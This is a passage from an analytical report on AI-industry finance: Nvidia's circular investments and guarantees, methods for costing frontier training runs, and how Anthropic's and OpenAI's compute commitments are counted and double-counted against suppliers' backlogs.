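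Nvidia's revenue split between hyperscalers and other buyers doesn't help much either, because hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, whose chip purchases Nvidia counts in the other group. In the July quarter, Nvidia moved one company into the hyperscale group because that company's business had changed, and revised the earlier figures to match.

Nvidia customers' unpaid bills rose from $40.7 billion in April to $63.1 billion in July, or from about 45 days of sales to about 60. Nvidia attributes the increase over the half-year to longer payment terms on large agreements with certain investment-grade customers. Five customers owed 70% of the July total, and one owed about $14 billion. The longer terms are vendor financing, though for customers who could easily have borrowed elsewhere. They mean that Nvidia records revenue longer before it receives the cash, but they are little evidence of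 whether the customers wanted the chips.

Some customers paid Nvidia in advance. These payments totaled $15.6 billion in the first half of the year, equal to about 9% of its revenue for the period. Buyers rarely pay before delivery unless they are worried about getting the goods, so this is some evidence that demand exceeded supply. However, Nvidia doesn't identify the buyers or say where their money came from.

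None of the 14 notes to Nvidia's July accounts covers related parties, presumably because stakes like its 3.5% of OpenAI are far below the usual 20% threshold. Readers therefore have to find the stakes, guarantees, cloud agreements and sales in separate notes, and can't match them to individual customers.

### The charge that Nvidia funds its own sales

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said that a very cynical observer could conclude that Nvidia was "just generating their own demand". He also thought that Nvidia had the cash to make these investments and that the stock market had rewarded it for them. He warned that Nvidia would be "double exposed" if AI spending faltered, which is the same danger as the IMF's wrong-way risk.

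Nvidia can afford the investments, but they are no longer a small use of spare cash. In the first half of the year, it spent $87.7 billion on other companies' shares, buybacks of its own shares and dividend payments, while its free cash flow was $69.9 billion. It also borrowed $25 billion.

Nvidia usually defends its investments by saying that they are small and that its customers have many other buyers. It was right when it told analysts in November 2025 that its strategic investments were small relative to its revenue, since the $4.95 billion it had spent on shares over nine months was about 3% of revenue. In the same nine months of 2026, it spent $58.1 billion, or 20% of its $293.6 billion of revenue. The size argument is therefore much weaker now, though the proportion fell in each quarter of 2026.

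Nvidia could also argue that demand has spread out. In August 2026, Huang said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas several laboratories were now growing at once. By saying so, he conceded that Nvidia's critics had a point in 2025. The argument is weaker because Nvidia and the cloud companies have also invested in several of the laboratories that now make up the wider demand.

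The 20% is a high estimate of the share of Nvidia's revenue in those nine months that came from its own investments. It assumes that every company Nvidia invested in was a customer and immediately spent all the money on its products. If 34 cents of each dollar reached Nvidia, as in the earlier rough estimate for laboratories, about $20 billion would have come back, or 7% of revenue. Some of the money went to companies that supply Nvidia or have nothing to do with its sales. Judging by its share purchases alone, Nvidia didn't pay for most of its own revenue.

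Hidden discounts are probably an even smaller problem. If Nvidia had overpaid by a fifth for every share it bought in those nine months, and the excess had all been a disguised discount on chips, its true revenue would have been about 4% lower than it reported. Most of the uncertainty about demand comes from not knowing how many chips customers would have bought without help.

Nvidia's share purchases are only part of the financing that supports its sales. Its guarantees also bring in lenders, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft fund laboratories that rent its chips. None of this financing lowers Nvidia's reported revenue, and Nvidia may not know the full amount. But it already estimates sales to its largest indirect customers, so it could publish its total sales to companies in which it owns shares or whose debts it guarantees.

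## What a training run costs

A chipmaker's revenue combines sales to many customers, so it can't show what one laboratory spent on one model. Estimates of that amount can differ by a factor of two even when they assume the same number of chips used for the same length of time, because "the cost of a training run" can mean several different quantities.

### One run at several prices

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days, which uses 216 million GPU-hours. The prices in the table are invented for illustration.

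| Kind of cost | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| List price, with no discount | $3.00 | $648 million |
| Price in the laboratory's contract | $2.00 | $432 million |
| Contract price after a 15% rebate in shares | $1.70 | $367 million |
| Cost to the company that owns the chips | $1.40 | $302 million |
| Price of buying the chips outright | n/a | $3.6 billion |

The $1.70 is the effective compute price, which is what a laboratory pays per GPU-hour minus the value of any shares, warrants, credits or guarantees it received in the same deal. Here the supplier gave the laboratory warrants worth 15% of its bill.

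The right figure depends on what it is for. An investor who wants to know how fast the laboratory is spending its cash should use $432 million, because warrants bring in no money until the laboratory can sell the shares. A newcomer with no bargaining power should budget $648 million. The $302 million figure is closest to the value of the equipment, power and labour that the run used up. Someone also has to provide the $3.6 billion before the run can start, though the run uses only about 5% of the chips' working life if they last six years. A law with a cost threshold has to specify which figure applies.

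The invented prices are similar to those of 2024. In its estimates for that year, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumed that Nvidia's H100 chip cost $1.50 to $3 per hour, with about $2 as the going rate. Computing was scarce in 2026 and cost far more. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that Anthropic leases the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, with more than 200,000 AI chips, for about $1.25 billion a month. That is at most $8.56 per chip-hour, and at that price the example run would cost $1.85 billion.

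The SpaceX price probably isn't typical, because Anthropic agreed to it during a shortage and can end the deal at short notice. Some of the chips are also more powerful than an H100, so they do more training per hour.

### What a chip costs its owner

The owner's cost per hour has four main parts:

owner's cost per hour = (installed price ÷ hours of use over the chip's life) + interest + power + operations

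Suppose a chip costs $24,000. Matsuoka multiplies the chip price by 1.5 to cover the rest of the system, which gives $36,000. If the chip runs for 7,500 of the 8,760 hours in a year, lasts six years and then has no resale value, its owner spreads the $36,000 over 45,000 hours, which comes to $0.80 an hour.

If the owner borrows the money at 8% and repays it evenly, it owes $18,000 on average. The interest is $1,440 a year, or $0.19 for each hour of use. Two kilowatts for the chip and its cooling cost $0.16 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Matsuoka allows $0.25 an hour for operations. The total is $1.40 an hour, excluding the cost of constructing the building.

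Changing only the assumed life has a large effect.

| Assumed life | Depreciation per hour | Owner's cost per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $0.80 | $1.40 | $302 million |
| Five years | $0.96 | $1.56 | $337 million |
| Four years | $1.20 | $1.80 | $389 million |
| Three years | $1.60 | $2.20 | $475 million |

At a contract price of $2, a cloud company whose chips last six years makes $0.60 an hour. If they last only three years, it loses $0.20 an hour, and its shareholders in effect pay $43 million of the laboratory's training bill. Nobody can know at the time of the run how long the chips will last.

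Idle time also raises the cost. If the chips are used only 5,000 hours a year and last six years, each chip-hour costs about $1.90 and the run costs $410 million. Interest has a smaller effect. A supplier's guarantee that cut the owner's interest rate from 9% to 6% would save about $0.07 per chip-hour, or $16 million on the run.

Matsuoka's own estimates for 2026 vary much more than the figures in the table. They are costs per petabyte of data that a chip moves from its memory, but the paper's assumptions allow conversion to hourly costs. A GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, costs about $2.76 an hour if its owner bought it in 2026 at peak memory prices and expects it to last four years. An older H100 that is already paid off costs only about $0.32 an hour for power and operations.

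At $0.32 an hour, the example run would cost about $70 million. But a company that trains on its own paid-off chips also gives up the rent it could have charged for them, which may be several dollars an hour in a shortage. An accountant might therefore record a small cost for one of Google's training runs, while an economist would count the lost rent.

### How long chips last

Companies that buy similar chips disagree about how long the chips will last. Google assumes six years for its servers. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta lengthened its estimate for some of its servers to five and a half years.

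The disagreement became public in November 2025, when the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits. Burry argued that they shouldn't assume longer useful lives for their chips when Nvidia replaces its products every two or three years, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because that is how long they use them, and that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used.

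An old chip still works after a new one comes out, but it can become a poor use of electricity. Matsuoka estimates that Nvidia's Rubin generation moves about 2.2 times as much data per watt as the H100. Where power is limited, an owner should retire an old chip once a new one would earn more profit from the same electricity, after paying for the new chip. That point comes later when new chips are expensive.

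The 2026 computing shortage supports the longer estimates of chip life. Anthropic was willing to pay a very high rent that year for Colossus 1, which opened in 2024. This is good evidence that AI chips can hold their value for two years when computing is scarce, but weak evidence that they will still earn money after six.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) lists useful life, utilisation and customers' willingness to pay among the assumptions that decide whether AI investment pays back. These assumptions tend to fail together. If demand for AI fell, owners would leave chips idle and retire them sooner. So if suppliers' money is supporting demand, it is also supporting the assumption that chips last six years. With a three-year life and 5,000 hours of use a year, the owner's cost in the example rises to about $3.10 an hour and the run costs about $670 million, more than twice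 the original figure.

Spreading a chip's price evenly over the years is also questionable for frontier training, which tends to use the newest chips. If a $36,000 chip loses 40% of its value in its first year, depreciation that year is $1.92 an hour instead of $0.80. With interest on the larger balance, the owner's cost is $2.64 an hour, and a run that year costs $570 million. Later users, who may only be answering customers' questions on the old chips, would pay less. Both methods charge the same total over the chip's life, but spreading the price evenly makes frontier models look cheaper to train.

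### When shares and computing are sold together

The effective price a laboratory pays for compute is hard to calculate when the supplier is also buying the laboratory's shares. Each contract may state a price, but the two companies care about the combined deal and can move value from one contract to the other.

Suppose the laboratory pays a cloud company $432 million for the 216 million GPU-hours, and the cloud company pays $300 million for some of the laboratory's shares. The laboratory has paid $132 million in cash, net, and has given up the shares. The real cost of its computing is therefore:

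effective cost = net cash paid + value of the shares given up

If other investors would also have paid $300 million for the shares, the computing cost $432 million, or $2 an hour. If they would have paid only $235 million, the cloud company overpaid by $65 million and the computing cost $367 million, or $1.70 an hour, the same as with the 15% rebate. If they would have paid $365 million, the laboratory undercharged by $65 million and its computing cost $497 million, or $2.30 an hour.

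The companies could also write different prices into the contracts without changing the bargain. In every case in the next table, the shares are worth $300 million and the laboratory pays $132 million in net cash, so the computing costs it $432 million.

| | Both prices too high | Both prices fair | Both prices too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent in the computing contract | $540 million | $432 million | $324 million |
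| Payment for the shares | $408 million | $300 million | $192 million |
| Net cash from the laboratory | $132 million | $132 million | $132 million |
| Apparent price per GPU-hour | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Error in the apparent cost | 25% too high | None | 25% too low |

When both prices are too high, the cloud company's overpayment for the shares hides a $108 million discount on the computing. The inflated rent also makes the shares look more valuable than they are, so anyone who valued the whole laboratory from this sale would get a figure 36% too high. Both companies might like this arrangement, because the laboratory can announce a higher valuation and the cloud company can announce larger sales. The accounting rules on payments to customers limit the benefit only if the cloud company values the shares correctly.

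When the rent for compute and the price of the laboratory's shares are both too low, the laboratory reports smaller losses and the cloud company gets a cheap stake. An outsider who looked only at the rent would then underestimate the cost of training.

A laboratory may also pay an inflated price for computing in order to raise money. If investors are reluctant, it might accept rent of $540 million to persuade the cloud company to pay $300 million for its shares. The formula counts the full $540 million as the cost of computing, though other customers could have rented the same chips for $432 million. It makes more sense to treat the extra $108 million as a cost of selling the shares, so the laboratory raised only $192 million net. The two contracts don't show whether the laboratory overpaid for this reason or negotiated badly.

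Outsiders can sometimes estimate one of the two values independently. For example, Anthropic's listing let them value the shares that suppliers bought at the public price. Neither side of the earlier deals is easy to value, because the shares had no market price and the published contracts omit the chip prices.

### Estimates from outside the laboratories

Researchers can avoid the bundling problem by setting the contracts aside, estimating how much computing a run used, and multiplying that by a market price. This gives an estimate of what the run would cost a typical buyer, which may be far from what the laboratory paid.

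*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a paper led by researchers at Epoch AI, set out three ways to estimate the cost of a training run. The first estimates the owner's cost by spreading the price of the hardware over its life and counting the final run's share, plus energy. The second multiplies the chip-hours by cloud rental prices. The third also counts the computing for experiments and the pay of research staff, for a few models with enough public information. By the first method, the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. The paper forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

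Matsuoka puts a frontier run at about $1.5 billion in 2026, which would mean that costs reached the forecast a year early. The same paper projects $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. It assumes that the computing in a frontier run grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the price of each unit of computing falls by 25% a year, or by only 10% if the memory shortage lasts. Spending therefore grows by a factor of 1.875 or 2.25 each year. The projection is proportional to the starting figure, so if the true cost in 2026 were $500 million, the same growth would give about $6 billion to $13 billion by 2030.

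Outsiders can also be very uncertain about the cost of a single past run, even a well-studied one. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated a training cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a duration of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the high figures gives almost $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, since all three figures would have to be at the same end of their ranges.

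For models with a published amount of computation, researchers use a different formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give it as:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation here means the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu, who write for Epoch AI, assume 15% to 35% for most training on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 19 million GPU-hours at 15% and about 8 million at 35%. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, it could cost from $12 million to $56 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, has lower utilisation, so the same amount of computation costs more.

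### The final run and the rest of the budget

All these methods are easiest to apply to the final run, which produces the model that a laboratory releases. Before that, the laboratory tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that fail or that it never releases. This earlier work can cost much more than the final run.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people then compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American laboratories. The figure was also based on renting chips, though DeepSeek had chips of its own.

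Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion as that year's share of research computing costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research computing for 2024, which brought total research and development computing to $5 billion. The final training runs of released models accounted for only about $480 million of that.

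The two-year assumption is a guess, and Epoch AI has said elsewhere that the split between "training" and "research" isn't entirely clear. But the conclusion holds under other assumptions. Final runs made up 12% of the total if OpenAI spent $1 billion on research computing in 2024, and 8% if it spent $3 billion. The spending figures include a forecast for the last quarter of 2024 because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September.

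Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The dollar amounts for final runs below are calculated from the shares they report.

| Laboratory | Period | Computing for research and development | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $480 million | 9.6% |
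| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu suggest that a laboratory behind the frontier needs fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Z.ai's share doesn't fit this. MiniMax's higher share does, but it depends on a very uncertain estimate for one video model, and without that family of models it falls to about 12%. Three laboratories are too few to settle the question.

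The method compares a total budget based on what a laboratory actually paid with a cost for the final runs based on an assumed market price, and circular deals make this mismatch worse. OpenAI rented its computing from Microsoft, its largest investor, probably at a discount. If it paid 25% less per GPU-hour than Epoch AI assumed, the final runs cost $360 million instead of $480 million, and their share of the budget was 7.2%. The Chinese figures have a different gap, because Z.ai's covers only services it bought from others, not research on its own hardware.

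These are shares of spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

If the invented run cost $432 million and final runs took 10% of the laboratory's research computing, the whole programme would cost $4.3 billion. At MiniMax's share, it would cost $1.9 billion. Either total may cover several models, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to one. Spending on the final run and on the whole programme can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, though each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before.

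Developers also pay for staff and data, on top of computing. The 2024 paper found that staff and AI chips were the largest costs of models such as GPT-4, at tens of millions of dollars each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff and $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figures include staff and chips that serve customers, but computing has clearly become the larger cost.

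About $1.1 billion of Anthropic's staff cost was paid in shares and options. Counting only cash would put staff cost at about $0.6 billion. Like a share-based rebate on chips, this pay costs the laboratory's other shareholders money without reducing its bank balance.

The cost of data is harder to estimate. Laboratories pay experts to write examples and publishers for access to text, but rarely disclose the amounts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That sum would be difficult to assign to any one model, and an estimate based on chip-hours would leave it out.

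### What Anthropic's filing shows

Before Anthropic filed to go public, most estimates of its training costs relied on leaks. Epoch AI used press reports from late 2025 to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and $2.7 billion on computing for inference that year. Anthropic's total expenses were about $9.7 billion, and the remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and other expenses.

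The prospectus gives much firmer totals. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion on research computing in six months, more than the leaked figure for all of 2025.

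If Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research computing and divided it as the three laboratories above did, the final runs for all the models it trained in the period would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion in total. But Anthropic may work quite differently from a small Chinese laboratory in 2025 or OpenAI in 2024.

Research spending also differs from training cost because it includes experiments, failed runs and models that Anthropic hasn't released. A six-month total can include the end of one model's development and the start of another's. Separating research from serving customers also takes judgment, because a model spends much of its time during reinforcement learning generating answers, just as it does for a customer.

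Higher prices can make spending on computing grow much faster than the quantity bought. Anthropic's computing cost rose 77%, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. About half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for more expensive short-term computing. If short-term computing cost twice as much as the rest, and Anthropic had bought almost none of it in the second quarter, the quantity of computing grew by only about 32%. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic hasn't said how much more the short-term computing cost.

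The SpaceX lease may account for much of the short-term bill. A full quarter at $1.25 billion a month would cost $3.75 billion. Dina, citing TechCrunch, instead links the higher costs to smaller cloud providers such as Nscale. Either way, the same training run could have cost Anthropic very different amounts that quarter, depending on whose chips it used.

Computing cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, up from 48%. The company expects to replace some of its short-term computing with cheaper capacity in data centres that partners run for it, and TechCrunch thought the squeeze on its margins was probably temporary. Forlini reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion, before interest, over five-year leases for these data centres. A fixed lease sets Anthropic's annual payments however long the chips last, and whoever owns the chips when the lease ends bears the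 risk that they are worth little.

An outsider still can't work out Anthropic's effective compute price from these figures. That would require the number of GPU-hours it bought, the prices it redacted from its contracts, and the value of the shares it sold to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the same relationships. The reported $8.9 billion is a reliable record of what Anthropic charged to its accounts for computing, but readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic also paid for some of that computing by selling shares for less than they were worth, or whether its suppliers paid for part of it by overpaying for shares.

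OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 have the same problem and give less detail. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, received about 81% of what OpenAI recorded as its cost of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the price differs from what an unrelated customer would have paid.

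## Adding up announcements, contracts and investment

Nobody keeps a single record of what the whole industry spends on AI compute. Estimates differ enormously because some people add up announcements and others add up construction bills. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Fed governor Lisa Cook (2026) said in May that companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans but had realised only a small portion of them.

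### From reported talks to cash

News reports use "deal" for anything from a rumour to a completed payment. The table orders the common figures by how easily the companies could still change or abandon them.

| Figure | What could still change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported talks | Everything, including whether there is a deal | A $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, reported in July 2026 |
| Letter of intent | The amount and timing, and usually whether to go ahead | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
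| Signed contract with exit rights | Either side may be able to leave | Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, worth nearly $45 billion |
| Take-or-pay contract | Late delivery, renegotiation or the buyer's failure | Anthropic's $110.0 billion minimum with Amazon |
| Begun lease | Renegotiation or the tenant's failure | A data centre that the landlord has handed over |
| Capital expenditure | Little, because the seller has usually delivered | Over $210 billion by four companies in the third quarter of 2026 |
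| Cash paid | Almost nothing | Nvidia's $58.1 billion for other companies' shares in nine months |

Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent became a $30 billion investment. Jensen Huang had by then called the larger figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026).

Exit rights can make the guaranteed spending under a signed contract much smaller than the headline figure. Anthropic's SpaceX contract runs until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, so at $1.25 billion a month it is committed at any point to only about $3.75 billion, or 8% of the headline figure.

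Announced capital expenditure can also differ from cash paid. Microsoft includes finance leases, which work much like purchases on credit, in the capital expenditure it announces. For the last quarter of 2025 it announced $37.5 billion, but it paid $29.9 billion in cash for property and equipment.

*Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026), an online map of circular deals, marks each deal as completed, signed, a letter of intent or paused. This is more informative than a single total, but the "signed" label is too broad. It covers both Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which Anthropic can leave in three months, and its deal with Amazon, which requires minimum payments until 2036.

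Figures for cash spent are the most reliable, but they are also the last to become available. Forecasters can learn little from 2026 payments about how many chips will be running in 2029, so they have to use contracts. They should discount the weaker contracts and avoid adding the value of any contract to cash already spent.

#### OpenAI's financing in July and August 2026

Nvidia's support for OpenAI's Ohio data centre shrank between the first reports and the signed contract. Francis puts the financing reported in July at $600 billion. The News International reported a $250 billion guarantee that month. The two figures probably cover different things, since a guarantee may be only part of a financing package. In August, Nvidia signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion.

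Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI is smaller than the press expected almost entirely because it covers a smaller site. The July report described a ten-gigawatt site, for which the guarantee would have been $25 billion per gigawatt. The signed guarantee covers about 4.25 gigawatts at $24.7 billion per gigawatt. If Nvidia took up its option to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the same rate, the guarantee would reach about $199 billion.

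### One payment in three headlines

Adding up deals can give the wrong total even when every deal is real. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, the lab pays all of it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $7 billion of that on chips.

| Transaction | Headline figure | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker buys shares in the laboratory | $10 billion | None |
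| Laboratory pays the cloud company | $10 billion | None |
| Cloud company buys chips | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Total | $27 billion | $7 billion |

The remaining $3 billion covers the cloud company's buildings, electricity, staff and profit. All three announcements are accurate, but their sum is almost four times the value of the new equipment. If the cloud company also announced a $5 billion loan to buy the same chips, the total would rise to $32 billion with no additional chips.

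Measuring at one point in the chain avoids double counting. The total is $7 billion for equipment, $10 billion for the laboratory's computing costs, and zero for payments by customers and independent investors, because all the money came from the chipmaker.

For example, a special-purpose company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found the arrangement spread across four other companies' filings. The special-purpose company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Adding the guarantee to the debt gives about $64 billion, but lenders advanced only about $35 billion. Anthropic's rent is another promise to pay for the same chips.

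### Spreading a contract over its years

Commitments also look larger than they are when writers compare a multi-year total with one year's revenue. A tenant who earns $60,000 a year and pays $20,000 in rent will pay $200,000 over a ten-year lease. That is more than three years' income, but the tenant can afford it.

It is more useful to compare each year's payment on a computing contract with that year's revenue than to compare the contract's total value with current revenue. Suppose a laboratory with $10 billion of yearly revenue signs a ten-year, $100 billion contract. Spread evenly, the contract would cost $10 billion a year, all of the laboratory's current revenue. But payments usually start small because the supplier has to build the capacity. If they rose from $2 billion in the first year to $15 billion in the last, the laboratory could easily pay at first but would have to grow to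 pay later.

#### Anthropic's $900 billion

Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases in early November 2026. It raised the total to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing and supporting infrastructure, including leases on sites that haven't opened.

Reports have compared these totals with revenue over different periods. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the $895.4 billion alongside third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, a ratio of 53. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gives $900.9 billion and nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, a ratio of 27. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives a ratio of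 13. None of these ratios shows whether Anthropic can pay, because the payments run until 2045.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The amount due in the first year is about 1.04 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and about 1.8 times its annualized computing and infrastructure costs. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, so the first year looks manageable. According to Sean, Anthropic also had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. Cirrone and Chu (2026) point out in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that Anthropic's $81.3 billion share sale would cover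 the first year's computing by itself.

Through the end of 2030, Anthropic would have to pay an average of $117 billion a year, almost three times its rate of spending on computing in the third quarter. The average is lower after 2030 because Anthropic hasn't signed most of its contracts for those years, and the ones it has signed probably fall mainly in the early 2030s. The drop doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to need less computing.

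Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows its revenue. He said it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects growth to turn out better about nine times in ten. This is a sensible safeguard if Anthropic's forecasts are good, but outsiders can't check them, and the company's commitments have grown a great deal since then.

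The total is less firm in later years. Of the $213.8 billion subject to conditions or termination rights, only $4.3 billion falls in the first year, according to Radar Digital. Such payments make up about 6% of the first year's payments, compared with 25% of later ones. The conditions include suppliers' ability to raise money, secure sites and get regulatory approval.

The $895.4 billion total also leaves out some likely spending. Anthropic estimates that it will pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed value. Most of that is for Google's AI chips between 2028 and 2031, which Sean puts at $125 billion to $150 billion. Depending on the purpose, it is reasonable either to remove every conditional contract from the total, which leaves $682 billion, or to add the high estimate of $175 billion, which gives $1.07 trillion.

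An earlier figure was $377 billion lower. In September 2026, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carried a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. The later total covers all of Anthropic's suppliers and runs to 2045, so not all of the difference can be treated as new contracts.

#### OpenAI's totals

OpenAI doesn't publish a table of its obligations, so its totals come from speeches, news reports and individual contracts.

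| Source of the total | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate announcement, January 2025 | $500 billion | Four years | A pledge by several companies |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Contracts and, probably, looser plans |
| Press reports of OpenAI's target, February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | A forecast of its computing spending |
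| Harrison Rolfes, PitchBook analyst, 2026 | Over $1.15 trillion | Not stated | Infrastructure obligations |
| Contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon | About $688 billion | Varies by contract | Signed deals |

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX launched Stargate, according to Construction Owners' *Data Center Boom Powers 2026 Construction* (2026). OpenAI's roughly $300 billion contract with Oracle is part of the same project, so adding it to Stargate's $500 billion counts much of the same construction twice.

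The $1.4 trillion figure covered eight years and the $600 billion figure covered five, so the lower figure is not necessarily a cut. If OpenAI had planned to raise annual spending from zero in eight equal steps, the first five years would have accounted for 15/36 of the total, or about $583 billion, which is close to the February target. If it had planned to spend the same amount each year, the first five years would have accounted for $875 billion, and the February target would be a real cut. OpenAI never published a yearly schedule that would settle the question.

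Rolfes's figure appears in Morningstar's *Ahead of IPOs, AI giants keep making circular deals*, where Rolfes describes it as OpenAI's obligations to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. It exceeds the known contracts with those three companies by about $460 billion, so it probably includes other suppliers or unsigned plans. The same article reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, warned that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if its revenue didn't accelerate. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, which OpenAI disputed, that the company had missed its internal growth targets.

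### The same promises in suppliers' backlogs

When a laboratory signs a take-or-pay contract, its supplier can usually report the minimum payments as contracted backlog, which US companies call remaining performance obligations. Adding the laboratory's commitments to the supplier's backlog therefore counts the same contract twice. Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion, of which it owed $276.2 billion, or 31%, to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are also its shareholders.

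In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy $35 billion of computing from Lambda, a cloud company that Nvidia backs. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute* that the seller in such a deal records the contract as backlog and uses it to borrow money for the data centre. The same $35 billion can therefore appear as Anthropic's commitment and Lambda's backlog, and also support Lambda's debt and Nvidia's forecast of chip sales.

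A seller's backlog can be much smaller than a contract's headline value, because accounting rules generally let the seller count only the period for which the customer can't leave without a substantial penalty. SpaceX could therefore probably count only about 90 days of its contract with Anthropic, not the headline value of nearly $45 billion. Anthropic's total includes contracts that it or its suppliers can end, so it may not match the suppliers' figures.

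A large part of the cloud companies' backlog comes from one or two AI labs. For each company, the table uses the latest date for which both the total backlog and at least one lab's share are known.

| Cloud company | Backlog | OpenAI's share | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (December 2025) | $625 billion | About 45% | About 5% |
| Oracle (November 2025) | $523 billion | Up to 57% | None known |
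| Amazon's cloud (September 2026) | $578 billion | Up to 24% | 19% |

Microsoft itself gave the 45% figure for OpenAI's share of its backlog. The other OpenAI shares are the announced value of its contracts divided by the backlog, so they are too high if the cloud company has already delivered some of the computing. Sean calculated Anthropic's share at Amazon, and its 5% share at Microsoft is based on its original $30 billion commitment. Google's backlog was in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum would be about 30% of a $400 billion backlog or 20% of a $600 billion one.

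These percentages overstate how much of the cloud companies' current sales comes from the laboratories, because customers who pay as they go add revenue but little backlog. They are more useful for judging future growth. If OpenAI failed, Oracle could lose more than half of its signed future sales, and some of the buildings Oracle had ordered would have no tenant.

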